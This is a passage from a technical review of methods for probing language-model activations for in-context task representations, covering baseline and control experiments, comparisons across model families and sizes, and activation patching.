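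In a last experiment that combined several kinds of regression, the model learned linear regression, sparse linear regression and a variant that shrinks negative outputs, but failed on quadratic regression. The main text reports that the activations for these tasks overlapped heavily despite the good performance, and suggests that one linear-regression algorithm could solve all the tasks the model had learned. But an appendix, citing the same figure, describes a mixture of linear, cubic and sinusoidal regression with clearly separated activations, so the evidence for overlap is uncertain.

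Removing attention heads one at a time gives some evidence for a common algorithm. The three kinds of regression the model had learned depended on many of the same heads, while the four basic tasks, which had separate sets of positions, each seemed to depend on different ones.

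## Checking that the probe reads the task and not the words

Matched tasks still leave some surface clues, such as the different lengths of the nine list operations, and many tasks can't be matched. Researchers can test whether a probe depends on those clues. It makes sense to start with the test that takes the least compute, which doesn't use the language model.

### A classifier that sees only the text

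A text-only classifier uses the same prompts and labels as the probe, but its input is word counts instead of activations. If it scores about as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the probe reads anything beyond the words.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses such a baseline for probes that detect unsafe prompts. It compares four classifiers. Three use TF-IDF, which counts how often each term occurs and gives more weight to terms that few prompts contain. Their terms are single words, single words plus pairs of neighbouring words, and sequences of three to five characters. The fourth classifier uses only the prompt's length. The best of the four serves as the baseline, so a poor choice of features is less likely to make the probe look good by comparison.

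For few-shot prompts, the text classifier should also get the length of each input and answer, which word counts can miss. It should not be able to compare answers with inputs. The examples determine the task, so a classifier that could compare them might score 100%, and no probe could beat it. Without the comparison, it should score about 56% on the nine list operations, which is their surface baseline.

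The words alone can account for most of a probe's good score. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), the best probe classified text into one of ten emotions with 63.6% accuracy, where chance was 10%. A TF-IDF classifier scored 54.6%, and a probe on the model's embeddings, before any layer had processed them, scored 54.5%. That leaves only nine of the 54 points above chance to be explained by the layers.

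Removing one clue can also leave another in place. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared mathematics problems with factual questions in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. In the first version of the data, prompt length alone separated the groups with 96.5% accuracy. Pairing prompts of nearly equal length left only 20 examples, so Nabi drew on more sources and matched the groups in bands ten tokens wide. In the resulting 400 examples, length alone separated the groups with 64.75% accuracy, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

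Yet TF-IDF still scored 96%, because mathematics problems and factual questions use different words. The probe scored 99.75%. On 400 prompts, that is one error instead of 16, so the evidence that the probe reads more than vocabulary is a difference of 15 prompts. Even that difference might arise only because activations represent words better than word counts do. Training a word-count classifier on "litres" doesn't help it with "gallons", whereas a language model already represents the two words similarly.

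*Structured but Silent* guards against this by adding a third baseline, a classifier on sentence embeddings from a separate model called E5. The labels combine three yes-or-no properties of a user's query: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it would change something, such as a booking. Random guessing would get all three right one time in eight. On 920 test queries, the word-based and embedding baselines got all three right 83–86% of the time, and probes on four models got them right 92–95% of the time.

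### Wording that points the wrong way

A lead of 6 to 12 points over the text could still come from reading surface cues slightly better. A harder test uses prompts whose wording suggests the wrong label. One of the 220 such queries in *Structured but Silent* mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 USB-C cables, then asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests that the model must look up live inventory, but the query already contains the answer.

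On these queries, the baselines got all three properties right 36–39% of the time and the probes 58–62%. The baselines scored low partly because the queries were designed to mislead anything that relies on wording. The drop in the probes' scores, from over 90% to about 60%, is more informative because it suggests that a good part of their original accuracy also came from wording cues.

Some misleading cues reduced the probe's accuracy more than others. For the Llama 3.1 8B model, the probe was still 97% accurate on queries with misleading cues about whether something would change. On queries with misleading cues about calculation, the probe was 67% accurate and the word-count classifier was 44% accurate, which is worse than tossing a coin.

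Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, ran a similar test on written reasoning. They divided solutions into steps of eight kinds, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic, and measured how well classifiers identified each kind. Their measure was AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random step of one kind above a random step of any other kind, so guessing gives 0.5. In Qwen3-8B, the AUROC was 0.718 for a classifier using a step's position in the solution, 0.849 for one using its words and 0.937 for a probe using its activations. On steps containing words typical of a different kind, the probe still reached 0.919.

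They also compared each step with two others, one of a different kind with similar wording and one of the same kind with different wording. If the probe mainly tracked wording, the step with similar wording should get the more similar score. In the median comparison, the step of the same kind did instead. This held for all eight kinds of step, but the confidence interval excluded zero for only five. The labels add some noise because GPT-5 assigned them, and it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 sampled steps.

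Labels like "mathematics problem" or "recalling a formula" are broader than in-context tasks, and they describe the text rather than a rule a model has to infer from examples. The methods are therefore more likely than the numerical results to carry over to in-context tasks.

A few-shot version of the misleading test is easy to build. In the task "choose the first of five", every list could contain only countries, so the answer to "France, Chile, Egypt, Japan, Peru" would be "France". A probe trained on ordinary prompts should still classify these prompts as the list task. If it classifies them as the country-to-capital task instead, it has learned to recognise country names.

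### Words that were absent from training

Building the training and test prompts from separate pools of words shows whether a probe has memorised individual words. If it has, its accuracy is high on familiar words and much lower on new ones.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes a probe that passes this test, although it isn't a probe for in-context tasks. It was trained on the activations of 80% of the words, each shown by itself, and tested on the other 20% inside sentences. In Llama2-7B, its AUROC was 0.91 on the test words in sentences and 0.94 on test words shown by themselves.

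The train-test split has to keep all variants of a word on the same side. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes that "dog", "Dog" and "dog" with a leading space are different tokens, so a random split can put one in the training data and another in the test data. The paper repeats its analysis with the variants grouped. In a few-shot study that includes a plurals task, "cat" and "cats" would also have to stay together.

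A probe could pass the test and still rely on topic. A model represents Peru and Chile in similar ways, so a probe that has learned to detect countries by training on half of them will probably recognise the other half. Researchers have to hold out whole topics to test for this.

*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tests probes that estimate how well learners know a language from the texts they write. Exams often tell candidates what to write about, so the topic of a text can indicate the level of the exam. The study withholds one collection of texts at a time from training and tests the probes on it. The probes fail to generalize to the withheld collections.

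List operations allow the same kind of test. One could train a probe on lists of animals and tools, then test it on lists of foods and colours. Holding out topics this way is possible only for rules that apply to any word. The country-to-capital task doesn't allow it, because every prompt has to contain countries.

### Shuffled answers

Todd and colleagues used prompts with shuffled answers to find influential attention heads. These prompts would work just as well for testing a probe, because they keep the same words, lengths and format.

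The researcher trains the probe on ordinary prompts, then tests it on shuffled ones, each labelled with the task its words came from. Accuracy should fall to the surface baseline or lower if the probe was relying on the task's rule. If accuracy barely changes, the probe was relying on vocabulary or length.

Prompts with wrong answers may also lower accuracy simply by producing unusual activations that any probe would misclassify. Training a second probe on shuffled prompts controls for this. Its accuracy measures the surface baseline directly, including clues that the designer overlooked. The difference in accuracy between the two probes, each tested on its own kind of prompt, estimates how much the pairing of inputs and answers contributes.

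Randomly shuffling eight answers leaves one in its original place on average, and about 63% of shuffled prompts keep at least one correct pair. One correct pair is enough to identify any of the nine list operations. Moving each answer to the next example, and the last answer to the first, avoids leaving correct pairs unless an answer occurs twice.

The other problem with shuffling answers within a prompt is that each answer's original input is still there. If the task is to choose the last of five words, each displaced answer is still the last word of some list in the prompt, so a model could recover the rule by matching answers to lists. Opiełka and colleagues avoid this by replacing the inputs. Their example of a corrupted antonym prompt pairs "House" with "Cold" and "Eagle" with "Small", but this changes the input vocabulary from adjectives to nouns. Taking the answers from other prompts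 for the same task preserves both the input and answer vocabularies and removes the matching inputs.

High accuracy on shuffled prompts doesn't prove that the model has no representation of the task. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) summarises earlier work that separates recognising a familiar task from learning a new mapping, and reports that models can recognise a task even without correct answers. Someone who sees English words next to unrelated French ones might also guess that the task is translation. If the model does the same, the probe's answer would be correct, but its score couldn't show whether the model had identified the task from the rule or the vocabulary.

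*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that partly separate attention heads are involved in recognising the task and in learning the mapping from texts to labels. One experiment scrambled the letters of the example texts but kept their labels, so that "I like it: positive" became "tkl iieI: positive". Disabling the task-learning heads then made little difference, because there was no mapping left to learn, but disabling the task-recognition heads still severely hurt performance.

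More drastic changes to the answers are harder to interpret. According to *In-Context Fixation* (2026), earlier research found that random labels barely hurt classification performance, but giving every example the same label cuts accuracy to 12% or less. A single label removes most of the answer vocabulary along with the rule, so a probe that failed on such prompts could have been relying on either the vocabulary or the rule.

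None of these studies trains a task probe on shuffled prompts. The nearest result is from Jiang and colleagues, who found that the separation between their letter tasks lost its usual pattern across layers when all the examples were wrong. Han and colleagues' class of prompts with random answers serves a similar purpose.

### Control labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* measures how much a probe can memorise by giving it a second job that only memory can do. The original job was to name the part of speech of each word, using 45 tags. For the control, every word got a random tag and kept it wherever it appeared. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

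selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the neural network could have reached its score largely by memorising words. The language model's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on real tags than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

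The gap can be hard to interpret. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the ideal classifier for a control task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task very unlike natural language. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it has a single tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the new probing method scored 74.48% on control labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap made it the least selective method compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

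Random labels can also provide a simpler check, for information leaking from the training data to the test data. Nabi's probe scored 48.75% on random labels for two groups, and the emotion probe scored 10.6% for ten groups when its training labels were shuffled. Both scores are close to chance, which suggests that nothing leaked. These controls randomise the label separately for each example, so a probe has no fixed link between a word and a label to memorise and reuse.

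More importantly for in-context tasks, a probe can be highly selective just because the prompts differ in topic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property in question. But a probe that separates translation prompts from country-to-capital prompts by detecting country names would do very well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it would be highly selective without reading the rule.

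A control has to preserve the shortcut that the researcher suspects the probe of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with early activations than with late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position, so position still predicts success. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

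For list operations, the probe may be reading the length of the answer instead of the task. To test this, a researcher could shuffle the labels "reverse" and "shift" among prompts whose answers are the same length. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still use length to predict them, so it should reach about 56% accuracy. Any accuracy above that on the real labels has to come from something other than length.

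### An untrained model

Running the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights shows how much the probe can read when the model has learned nothing. In an untrained transformer, attention mixes earlier tokens fairly indiscriminately, so the colon before an answer receives a rough blend of the prompt's words. A probe may be able to detect country names or capital letters in that blend. If it scores nearly as well on the random copy as on the trained model, its accuracy is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

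Alain and Bengio found that random layers can improve a probe's score, which is a reason to test the probe on an untrained model too. Jiang and colleagues' letter tasks passed this check, since the U-shaped curve appeared only in the trained model. Even if the score for the untrained model is low, the probe may be reading topic rather than task, because training also teaches a model to represent topics more clearly.

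### A different prompt format

All of these controls can use a single prompt template, so a probe that passes them may still have learned only how that template presents a task. To check, the researcher trains the probe on one format, such as "Q:" and "A:", and tests it on another, such as arrows, multiple-choice questions or written instructions. If accuracy drops to chance, or the probe predicts the same wrong task for nearly every prompt, its directions don't carry over to the new format.

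Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, examined how far task representations persist across such changes. They used seven relations, including antonyms, translation and cause and effect, each in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. With 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, they ran 1,050 prompts on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

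The function vectors for a given relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. The format thus affected the vectors far more than the relation did, although the vectors still clustered by relation within a format.

Adding the vectors to the model had corresponding effects. For the query "salty", the antonym vector from English open-ended prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The antonym vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points, because the answers to those prompts were in a form such as "(d)".

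Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads that represent a relation in the same way in every format. For each attention head, they measured how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts. They checked how well these similarities matched a table that marked which pairs shared a relation, whatever their format. They call the sum of the best heads' outputs a concept vector. Antonym concept vectors from English, French and multiple-choice prompts raised "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points, respectively. The top five heads for concept vectors did not overlap with the top five for function vectors in any of the four models.

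Near-orthogonal vectors can still share information about the task. Suppose that each vector is the sum of a format part with 90% of its squared length and a task part with 10%, and that different parts are at right angles. Vectors for two tasks in the same format then have a cosine similarity of 0.90. Vectors for the same task in two formats have a similarity of only 0.10, even though their task part is identical. A linear probe could ignore the format part and read the task perfectly. Opiełka and colleagues conclude from the near-orthogonality that no format-independent task representation is linearly accessible in the function vectors, but training a probe on one format and testing it on another would test this more directly.

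### Why studies disagree about shared heads

Two other studies compare prompts that give examples with prompts that state the task, and they seem to reach opposite conclusions. Davidson and colleagues listed 20 influential heads for each kind of prompt. The two lists shared four heads in Llama-3.1-8B and seven in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. That overlap is small, but more than chance. Two random lists of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 heads on average.

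Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, describe "lexical task heads", which are attention heads whose output, when converted into words, describes the task. For antonyms, these heads produce words like "opposite" and "reverse". On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were shared between prompts that contain examples and prompts that contain an instruction. One head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produces "cities" for both kinds of country-to-capital prompt, and words related to "companies" for prompts about the makers of products.

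The studies select heads by different criteria. Davidson and colleagues rank all heads by how much they raise the probability of the correct answer, averaged over tasks. Yang and colleagues build a separate list for each task, based on what the heads' outputs mean. Their threshold is low, since a head qualifies if one of its top ten words matches a list of descriptive terms in at least 10% of the prompts that the model answered correctly. The heads that most affect the answer can therefore differ between kinds of prompt, while many of the heads whose outputs describe the task stay the same. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a common representation that their method doesn't detect.

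A word that names the task can also name the topic. "Cities" describes the expected answers as much as the rule, so it is weaker evidence that the probe reads the task than "opposite", which doesn't describe the topic of any antonym prompt. A patching control by Yang and colleagues helps separate task from topic. Activations from prompts asking for a country's currency did not affect the capital task in the same way as activations from capital prompts, even though both kinds of prompt contain countries.

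The lexical task heads and the concept-vector heads both carry information across formats, but they are probably different heads. Patching lexical task heads recovered 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task, on prompts that didn't state the task. Concept vectors had almost no effect on such prompts and worked only when the relation was already present. The methods also differ. Opiełka and colleagues required a head to represent all seven relations, and multiple choice is a bigger format change than switching from examples to an instruction.

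A probe on the residual stream receives the summed output of all these heads. If it is trained on one format, nothing in its training favors the signal that stays the same across formats, so it may fail on a new format even though the model contains a more general representation. A better design is to subtract each format's average activation, then train the probe on two formats and test it on a third.

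### A checklist for the list-operation study

The table lists the controls in order. For each control, it shows what result would count against a probe for the nine list operations and whether Li and colleagues report running that control.

| Control | Result that would count against the probe | Reported? |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only classifier | It scores about as well as the probe | No |
| Misleading wording | The probe names the task that the words suggest | No |
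| New words or topics | Accuracy falls sharply | No |
| Shuffled answers | Accuracy stays about the same | No |
| Labels shuffled within groups of equal length | Accuracy is as high as on the real labels | No |
| Untrained model | Accuracy is nearly as high as in the trained model | No |
| New prompt format | Accuracy falls to chance | No |

Li and colleagues do have other safeguards. They test on held-out activations, use tasks with shared vocabulary, read only format tokens, and check whether a probe works at a token it wasn't trained on. They also find that the task isn't readable before the first complete example, which makes a leak between training and test data unlikely.

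Shuffling the answers would be the most useful of the missing controls. It preserves length, the main clue left in the nine tasks, and requires no new tasks or models. If a probe trained on shuffled prompts scored about 56%, length would account for everything it could read without the rule, and any accuracy the original probe had above 56% would depend on how inputs and answers are paired.

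## Comparing model families and sizes

Shuffled answers and the other controls test one model at a time. When researchers compare two models, the probe scores can also differ because the models have different depths, widths or tokenisers, or because one model does the tasks better.

### What a fair comparison needs

Layer numbers can't be compared directly between models with different numbers of layers. Layer 15 is nearly halfway through Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, but only a quarter of the way through Gemma 3 27B, which has 62. Dividing the layer number by the number of layers gives the relative depth, and some results from separate studies are similar on that scale. Han and colleagues found that Task Decodability in Llama-3.1-8B peaked at a relative depth of 47% for parts of speech and 41% for logical operators. Li and colleagues found that patching in Gemma 3 27B worked best at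 a relative depth of 47% for most tasks.

Small differences in relative depth are unreliable, because the layers that Li and colleagues tried were 6% of the depth apart in the 12B model and 10% apart in the 27B model. The best depth can also vary by property within the same model. In *Structured but Silent*, the best layers of Llama 3.1 8B for three properties of a query were at 22%, 44% and 50% of the depth. Using one relative depth for all models could favour models that peak there, so it is safer to choose each model's layer on validation data, from the same number of candidates.

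Both models should get the same prompts with the same number of examples, and both probes should be trained on the same number of activations. The inputs may still differ because the models use different tokenisers. One tokeniser might keep "jackfruit" whole while another splits it into three pieces. Binary numbers are a worse case, since a model that receives 01101 as five separate digits can compute AND more easily than one that receives it in two chunks. For list operations, using only words that are single tokens in every model removes most of the problem.

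Width, the number of dimensions in a model's activations, is harder to equalise. The largest of the three Gemma 3 models is about twice as wide as the smallest, so a linear probe has twice as many weights to fit with the same number of training activations. The extra dimensions may hold more information about the task or just make it easier for the probe to overfit. Projecting both sets of activations onto the same number of random directions, say 2,000, would give the probes equal numbers of weights and roughly preserve the distances between activations. The scale of the activations also varies between models, and a learning rate that works for one model may leave another's probe undertrained.

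A larger model could also get a higher probe score simply because it is better at the tasks, since a model that can't do a task may not have inferred its rule. Researchers can control for this by comparing only prompts that both models answer correctly. The comparison then tests whether models that solve the same problem represent it equally clearly.

Finally, the scores must be below the ceiling. Suppose the activations for two tasks are normally distributed with the same standard deviation along the direction that best separates them. If the task means are six standard deviations apart in one model, a linear rule is 99.87% accurate. If they are 12 apart in another, it almost never makes a mistake. With 25 test activations per task, the first model would still get a perfect score 93% of the time, so the two models would usually score the same even though the second separates the tasks twice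 as widely.

Cheng and Zhang give an example of this within one model. On tokens in the worked examples, their probe scored 100% at layers 4, 12 and 20, so we can't use those scores to tell the layers apart. On the first token of the query, it scored 62.5%, 83.3% and 75.0%, which are all multiples of 1/24. If the test set had only 24 items, the largest gap is five items, which could easily be due to chance.

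Even a perfect score may not show what a probe is reading. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, and reached 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40. Accuracy fell to chance after they removed whatever the activations shared with the source of the question, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Their conclusion that format drove the whole result goes a little too far, because each type of reasoning came from its own benchmark, so removing information about the source also removed information about the type. The experiment does show that the perfect score gave no reason to prefer reasoning over format as the explanation, and the same score on a second model wouldn't have helped decide between them.

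### Gemma 3 and Qwen3 on the same tasks

Li and colleagues ran their decoding experiment on Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion, using both the 14 simple tasks and the nine list operations. They say decoding accuracy stays high when the tasks share vocabulary, and they don't attribute any difference in accuracy to model size or family. Their heat maps show a pattern common to all six models but don't give enough information to rank them.

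Ranking the Gemma 3 models would probably be meaningless, because their best scores on the answer colon in the earlier version of the paper differ by at most two errors in about 500.

Model size could have a real effect on the list operations that is too small to show in the average. If a smaller model's probe were 10 points worse at telling reversal from shifting in lists of three, this would affect two of the nine tasks and lower the average by 2.2 points. That is within the margin of error, which is almost 3 points for 225 test activations and an accuracy around 95%. Training a probe on one token and testing it on another would be a better way to look for the effect, because accuracy on list operations was only about 75–80% in that test. Li and colleagues ran it only on the largest Gemma 3 model.

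The two families differ in how activations change as the prompt gets longer. In Gemma 3, the scatter and size of activations at the answer colon tend to shrink, which Li and colleagues interpret as the model settling on a stable representation of the task. In some Qwen3 models, both grow instead.

If every activation grows by 20%, the variance within each task and the squared distance between task means both grow by 44%. TDNV and the accuracy of the best linear rule stay the same, so an increase in within-task variance alone doesn't show that tasks become harder to tell apart in Qwen3.

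Patching works best in the middle layers at every model size, but the two families differ more clearly in which tasks are hard to transfer. Counting colours and counting fruit are hard in both. In Gemma 3 the other hard task is choosing the middle word of five, while in Qwen3 the others are choosing the first word and translating into French. A task counted as hard in Qwen3 if vectors from 32-shot prompts never recovered more than half of the 32-shot accuracy at any size. So a family's high decoding accuracy on a task is a poor predictor of whether patching will work on it.

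Some differences between families may come from the method. Li and colleagues made Qwen3 perform tasks by adding function vectors, but the same method failed in Gemma 3. They suspect that Gemma 3's normalisation and the growing size of its activations mean it needs a stronger signal in later layers. They had already adapted the method to model size, building the vectors from 16 attention heads in the 4B models and 80 in the 27B model.

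The only table that covers all six models shows no steady improvement with size. It reports results on the mixed tasks, where the model has to switch rules after a comma. Li and colleagues replaced the activations at that comma with those from the matching comma in an 8-shot prompt, then measured accuracy on the next answer. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy was 0.455, 0.295 and 0.413 in Gemma 3, and 0.198, 0.293 and 0.248 in Qwen3.

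### The same tasks are hard in different models

Han and colleagues repeated their matched tasks on Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and on Llama-3.1-70B. The tasks that had separated well in Llama-3.1-8B mostly separated well in these models too. In every model, the clearest results were for nouns, pronouns and verbs among the parts of speech, and for AND, NAND, OR and NOR among the operators. Within each model, accuracy tended to be higher on tasks with higher decodability.

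These results appear as scatter plots, with one point per task and a line of best fit. They show how tasks rank within each model, and Han and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether the 27B or 70B model separates the tasks better overall than the 2B one. With six tasks per family, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5% level. It is reassuring that the slope is the same in five models, but they all had the same tasks, so the five results aren't independent confirmations.

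Han and colleagues suggest that the models agree because they learned from similar text, such as Common Crawl and Wikipedia. The agreement could equally come from the tasks, since the imbalance between zeros and ones in the answers for these four operators is the same for every model.

The imbalance could even produce the correlation with accuracy. With random inputs, a model that always answered 00000 would be right (3/4)⁵, or 24%, of the time on AND and NOR, and one that always answered 11111 would do equally well on OR and NAND. No fixed answer is right more than about 3% of the time on XOR or XNOR. The same four operators would then score higher on both decodability and accuracy, so the two would correlate in every model even if no model had inferred an operator. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 26% accuracy, compared with the 17% that the fixed answers would average. This explanation doesn't apply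 to the parts of speech, so the correlation there is more interesting.

The paper also reports a result for a model without attention, but it is inconsistent about which model. In the main text and a figure caption, the model is an 8-billion-parameter Mamba, a state-space model, which carries information forward in a fixed-size state instead of looking back at earlier tokens. In the appendix, it is a two-layer LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, with 512 units per layer. Decodability rose with accuracy in whichever model was used. This hints that the relationship isn't peculiar to transformers, but it is weak evidence.

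### Where size does make a difference

The clearest effect of size comes from much smaller models. Jiang and colleagues measured TDNV in models with 14 million to 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family built for studying scale and training. The larger models separated the tasks better in their middle layers. They also did the tasks better, both with ordinary examples and with a task vector from the best layer patched in.

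This comparison meets several of the conditions for fairness. The models belong to one family, and the measure doesn't depend on the overall scale of the activations or have a ceiling at 100%. But the comparison doesn't hold performance constant. A 14-million-parameter model may fail to work out "two letters on" from examples, in which case its poor separation reflects a missing ability. The experiment therefore can't show whether a 410-million-parameter model would represent a task more clearly than a smaller one that solved it equally well.

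The shape of the curve across layers varies much less than its height. Jiang and colleagues found that TDNV fell and then rose in Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-J, DeepSeek-Coder and Mamba. The Mamba result is unambiguous, so a model doesn't need attention to separate tasks best somewhere in its middle layers.

Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, also report that tasks become easier to decode with scale, but their evidence is weak. They averaged the final-layer activations over all the tokens in a prompt and trained a probe to distinguish sentiment analysis, addition and factual questions. Accuracy was 67% for distilgpt2, 60% for gpt2 and 73% for gpt2-medium. They call this a consistent improvement, although gpt2 did worse than the smaller distilgpt2.

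The tasks are also a poor test of whether a probe detects rules. Additions contain digits and film reviews contain opinions, so a classifier that saw only the words should separate the three tasks easily. Since the problem is so easy, probe accuracy of 60–73%, where guessing gives 33%, probably reflects the averaging or the amount of data more than the models. The plots are inconclusive too. Raja and Vats found clearer clusters in gpt2 than in gpt2-medium with four tasks, but the reverse with three.

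### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, avoids many of these difficulties because the architecture, width and tokeniser stay the same and only the weights change.

Han and colleagues tested checkpoints of OLMo-7B from step 1,000 to step 500,000, with four examples per prompt. Task Decodability and the accuracy of the model's answers rose together, and more gradually than in the small transformers trained on regression tasks. Han and colleagues suggest that a language model learns so many tasks at once that the individual changes are hard to distinguish. Averaging could also produce a gradual rise, since the average over 12 tasks would climb smoothly even if each task became decodable suddenly but at a different time.

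The joint rise in decodability and accuracy is also weaker evidence of a connection than it looks, because nearly everything about a language model improves during training. Vocabulary size and spelling would presumably correlate with decodability too. The evidence would be stronger if the tasks whose decodability rose early were also the ones whose accuracy rose early.

Comparisons across training checkpoints need to include the untrained model, too. *Learning to Read Out* follows probes through the training of Pythia-6.9B. On one test, choosing the right one of two names, the probe already scored 0.928 before the model had any training. Someone who looked only at later checkpoints might conclude that the model had learned a distinction that its random weights had already preserved from the text. Jiang and colleagues also started from the untrained model when they followed Amber, which has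 6.7 billion parameters. Its TDNV curve was flat at first and became more distinctly U-shaped as training went on.

### Four families of similar size

*Structured but Silent* compares four families at nearly the same size, using the same queries for each. The probes had to identify all three properties of a query, and the models also had to state them in words after seeing four labelled examples:

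| Model | Probe, ordinary queries | Probe, misleading queries | Model's own answer, ordinary queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 60.5% | 68.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 62.3% | 59.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8% | 60.9% | 69.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.5% | 58.2% | 54.3% |

On ordinary queries, the four probes score within 2.3 points of one another. The 95% confidence interval for Llama alone, 92.5% to 95.4%, includes all four scores, so there is no good evidence that any family does better than the others. The ranking also changes on the misleading queries, where Qwen moves from joint last to first.

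Scores for the models' own answers, however, span 15 points, so families with similar probe scores can respond to a prompt very differently. Some of that spread may come from how well each model follows the required answer format, but similar probe scores still do not reliably indicate that two models have similar abilities.

### How far the evidence on scale reaches

Among very small models, larger ones clearly separate in-context tasks better, but they are also learning to do the tasks. Between 2 and 70 billion parameters, no study here shows that larger models separate the tasks better. It is plausible that separation improves until a model can do the tasks, and that probe scores then hit their ceiling. But the studies with scores well below the ceiling used different tasks and measures from the studies near it, and nobody has tested one set of matched tasks across the whole range of sizes.

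Even a clear difference between two model sizes might be caused by something other than size. In the small copying models of Bruijns and colleagues, changing the order of the training data was enough to change how easily a probe could read the task. Developers usually release only one training run for each size of a large model, so researchers can't tell whether a difference comes from size or from chance variation in training.

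A better test would give the nine list operations to every size in one family, with one to four examples to keep scores below the maximum. It would use only prompts that all the models answer correctly and report confusions between look-alike tasks separately.

All of these comparisons use open models, and the largest has 70 billion parameters. The strongest systems of late 2026 are far more capable. They may well separate rules, such as XOR, that Llama-3.1-8B confuses with random answers. That is an extrapolation from their ability to do such tasks, since their activations weren't available for any of these studies.

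## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe's score shows only that an outside classifier can extract the task from an activation. The probe learns its own weights, which differ from those in the model's later layers. Suppose everything after a given layer reads the activation *h* through a matrix *M*, while the probe reads it along a direction *w*. Adding *cw* to *h* changes the probe's score by *c*‖*w*‖² and changes *Mh* by *cMw*. If *Mw* is zero, the probe's prediction can switch from "reverse" to "shift" while the model's answer stays the same.

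To find out whether the model uses the information a probe reads, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answers change. They can insert an activation into a run that lacks the task, to test whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. They can also remove the information from a run that has the task, to test whether the behaviour depends on it. The results can differ, because a model with several copies of the information can still do the task after one is removed.

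### Patching one token at a time

Li and colleagues patched the same format tokens that they had probed. Like Hendel and colleagues, they moved activations from few-shot prompts into prompts without examples. They patched each activation onto the same kind of token it came from, such as "Q" or a line break, and searched for the best layer separately for each kind. They compared the model's accuracy after patching with its normal few-shot accuracy, counting only exact matches as correct.

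The answer colon restored most of the 14 simple tasks, and worked better when more examples came before it. The other four tokens restored almost nothing in most tasks, although a probe could identify the task from them almost perfectly. The paper therefore distinguishes between identifiable and transferable representations.

The model might use the information at "Q" even if a patch there fails. The patched activation has to influence the answer colon by itself, through attention in the remaining layers. In a normal 8-shot prompt, the answer colon can attend to nine "Q" tokens and all the examples, so the model might combine many weak signals even if none is enough alone.

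Some of the other tokens, however, partly restored the product–company task, picking out a colour, choosing the first of five words, and several tasks with longer answers. In Qwen3, "Q" did too. Li and colleagues suspect this happens because the answer sometimes begins with the same token as the input. The model would then get some answers right, and all of them in the choose-first task, if the patch merely made it copy the start of the question.

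They therefore excluded questions whose answer was the first word of the input when they tested whether activations work at a different kind of token. Activations from the question colon still partly restored some tasks when inserted at the answer colon. In Qwen3, activations from the answer colon also had some effect when inserted at other tokens. The first result suggests that the question colon contains some usable task information that has no effect at its usual position. The second suggests that other tokens can pass on a task if they receive a strong enough representation of it. So the two kinds of representation overlap and differ partly in degree.

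### Tasks that one vector cannot carry

The two counting tasks, colours and fruit, were hard to transfer in all three Gemma 3 models. With 32 examples in the prompt, the models had become much better at counting, but a vector from the same prompt recovered less than half of that accuracy. Even the recovered part is weak evidence of a counting rule, because the answers are a few number words and a vector that only made the model reply with a number word would sometimes produce the right one.

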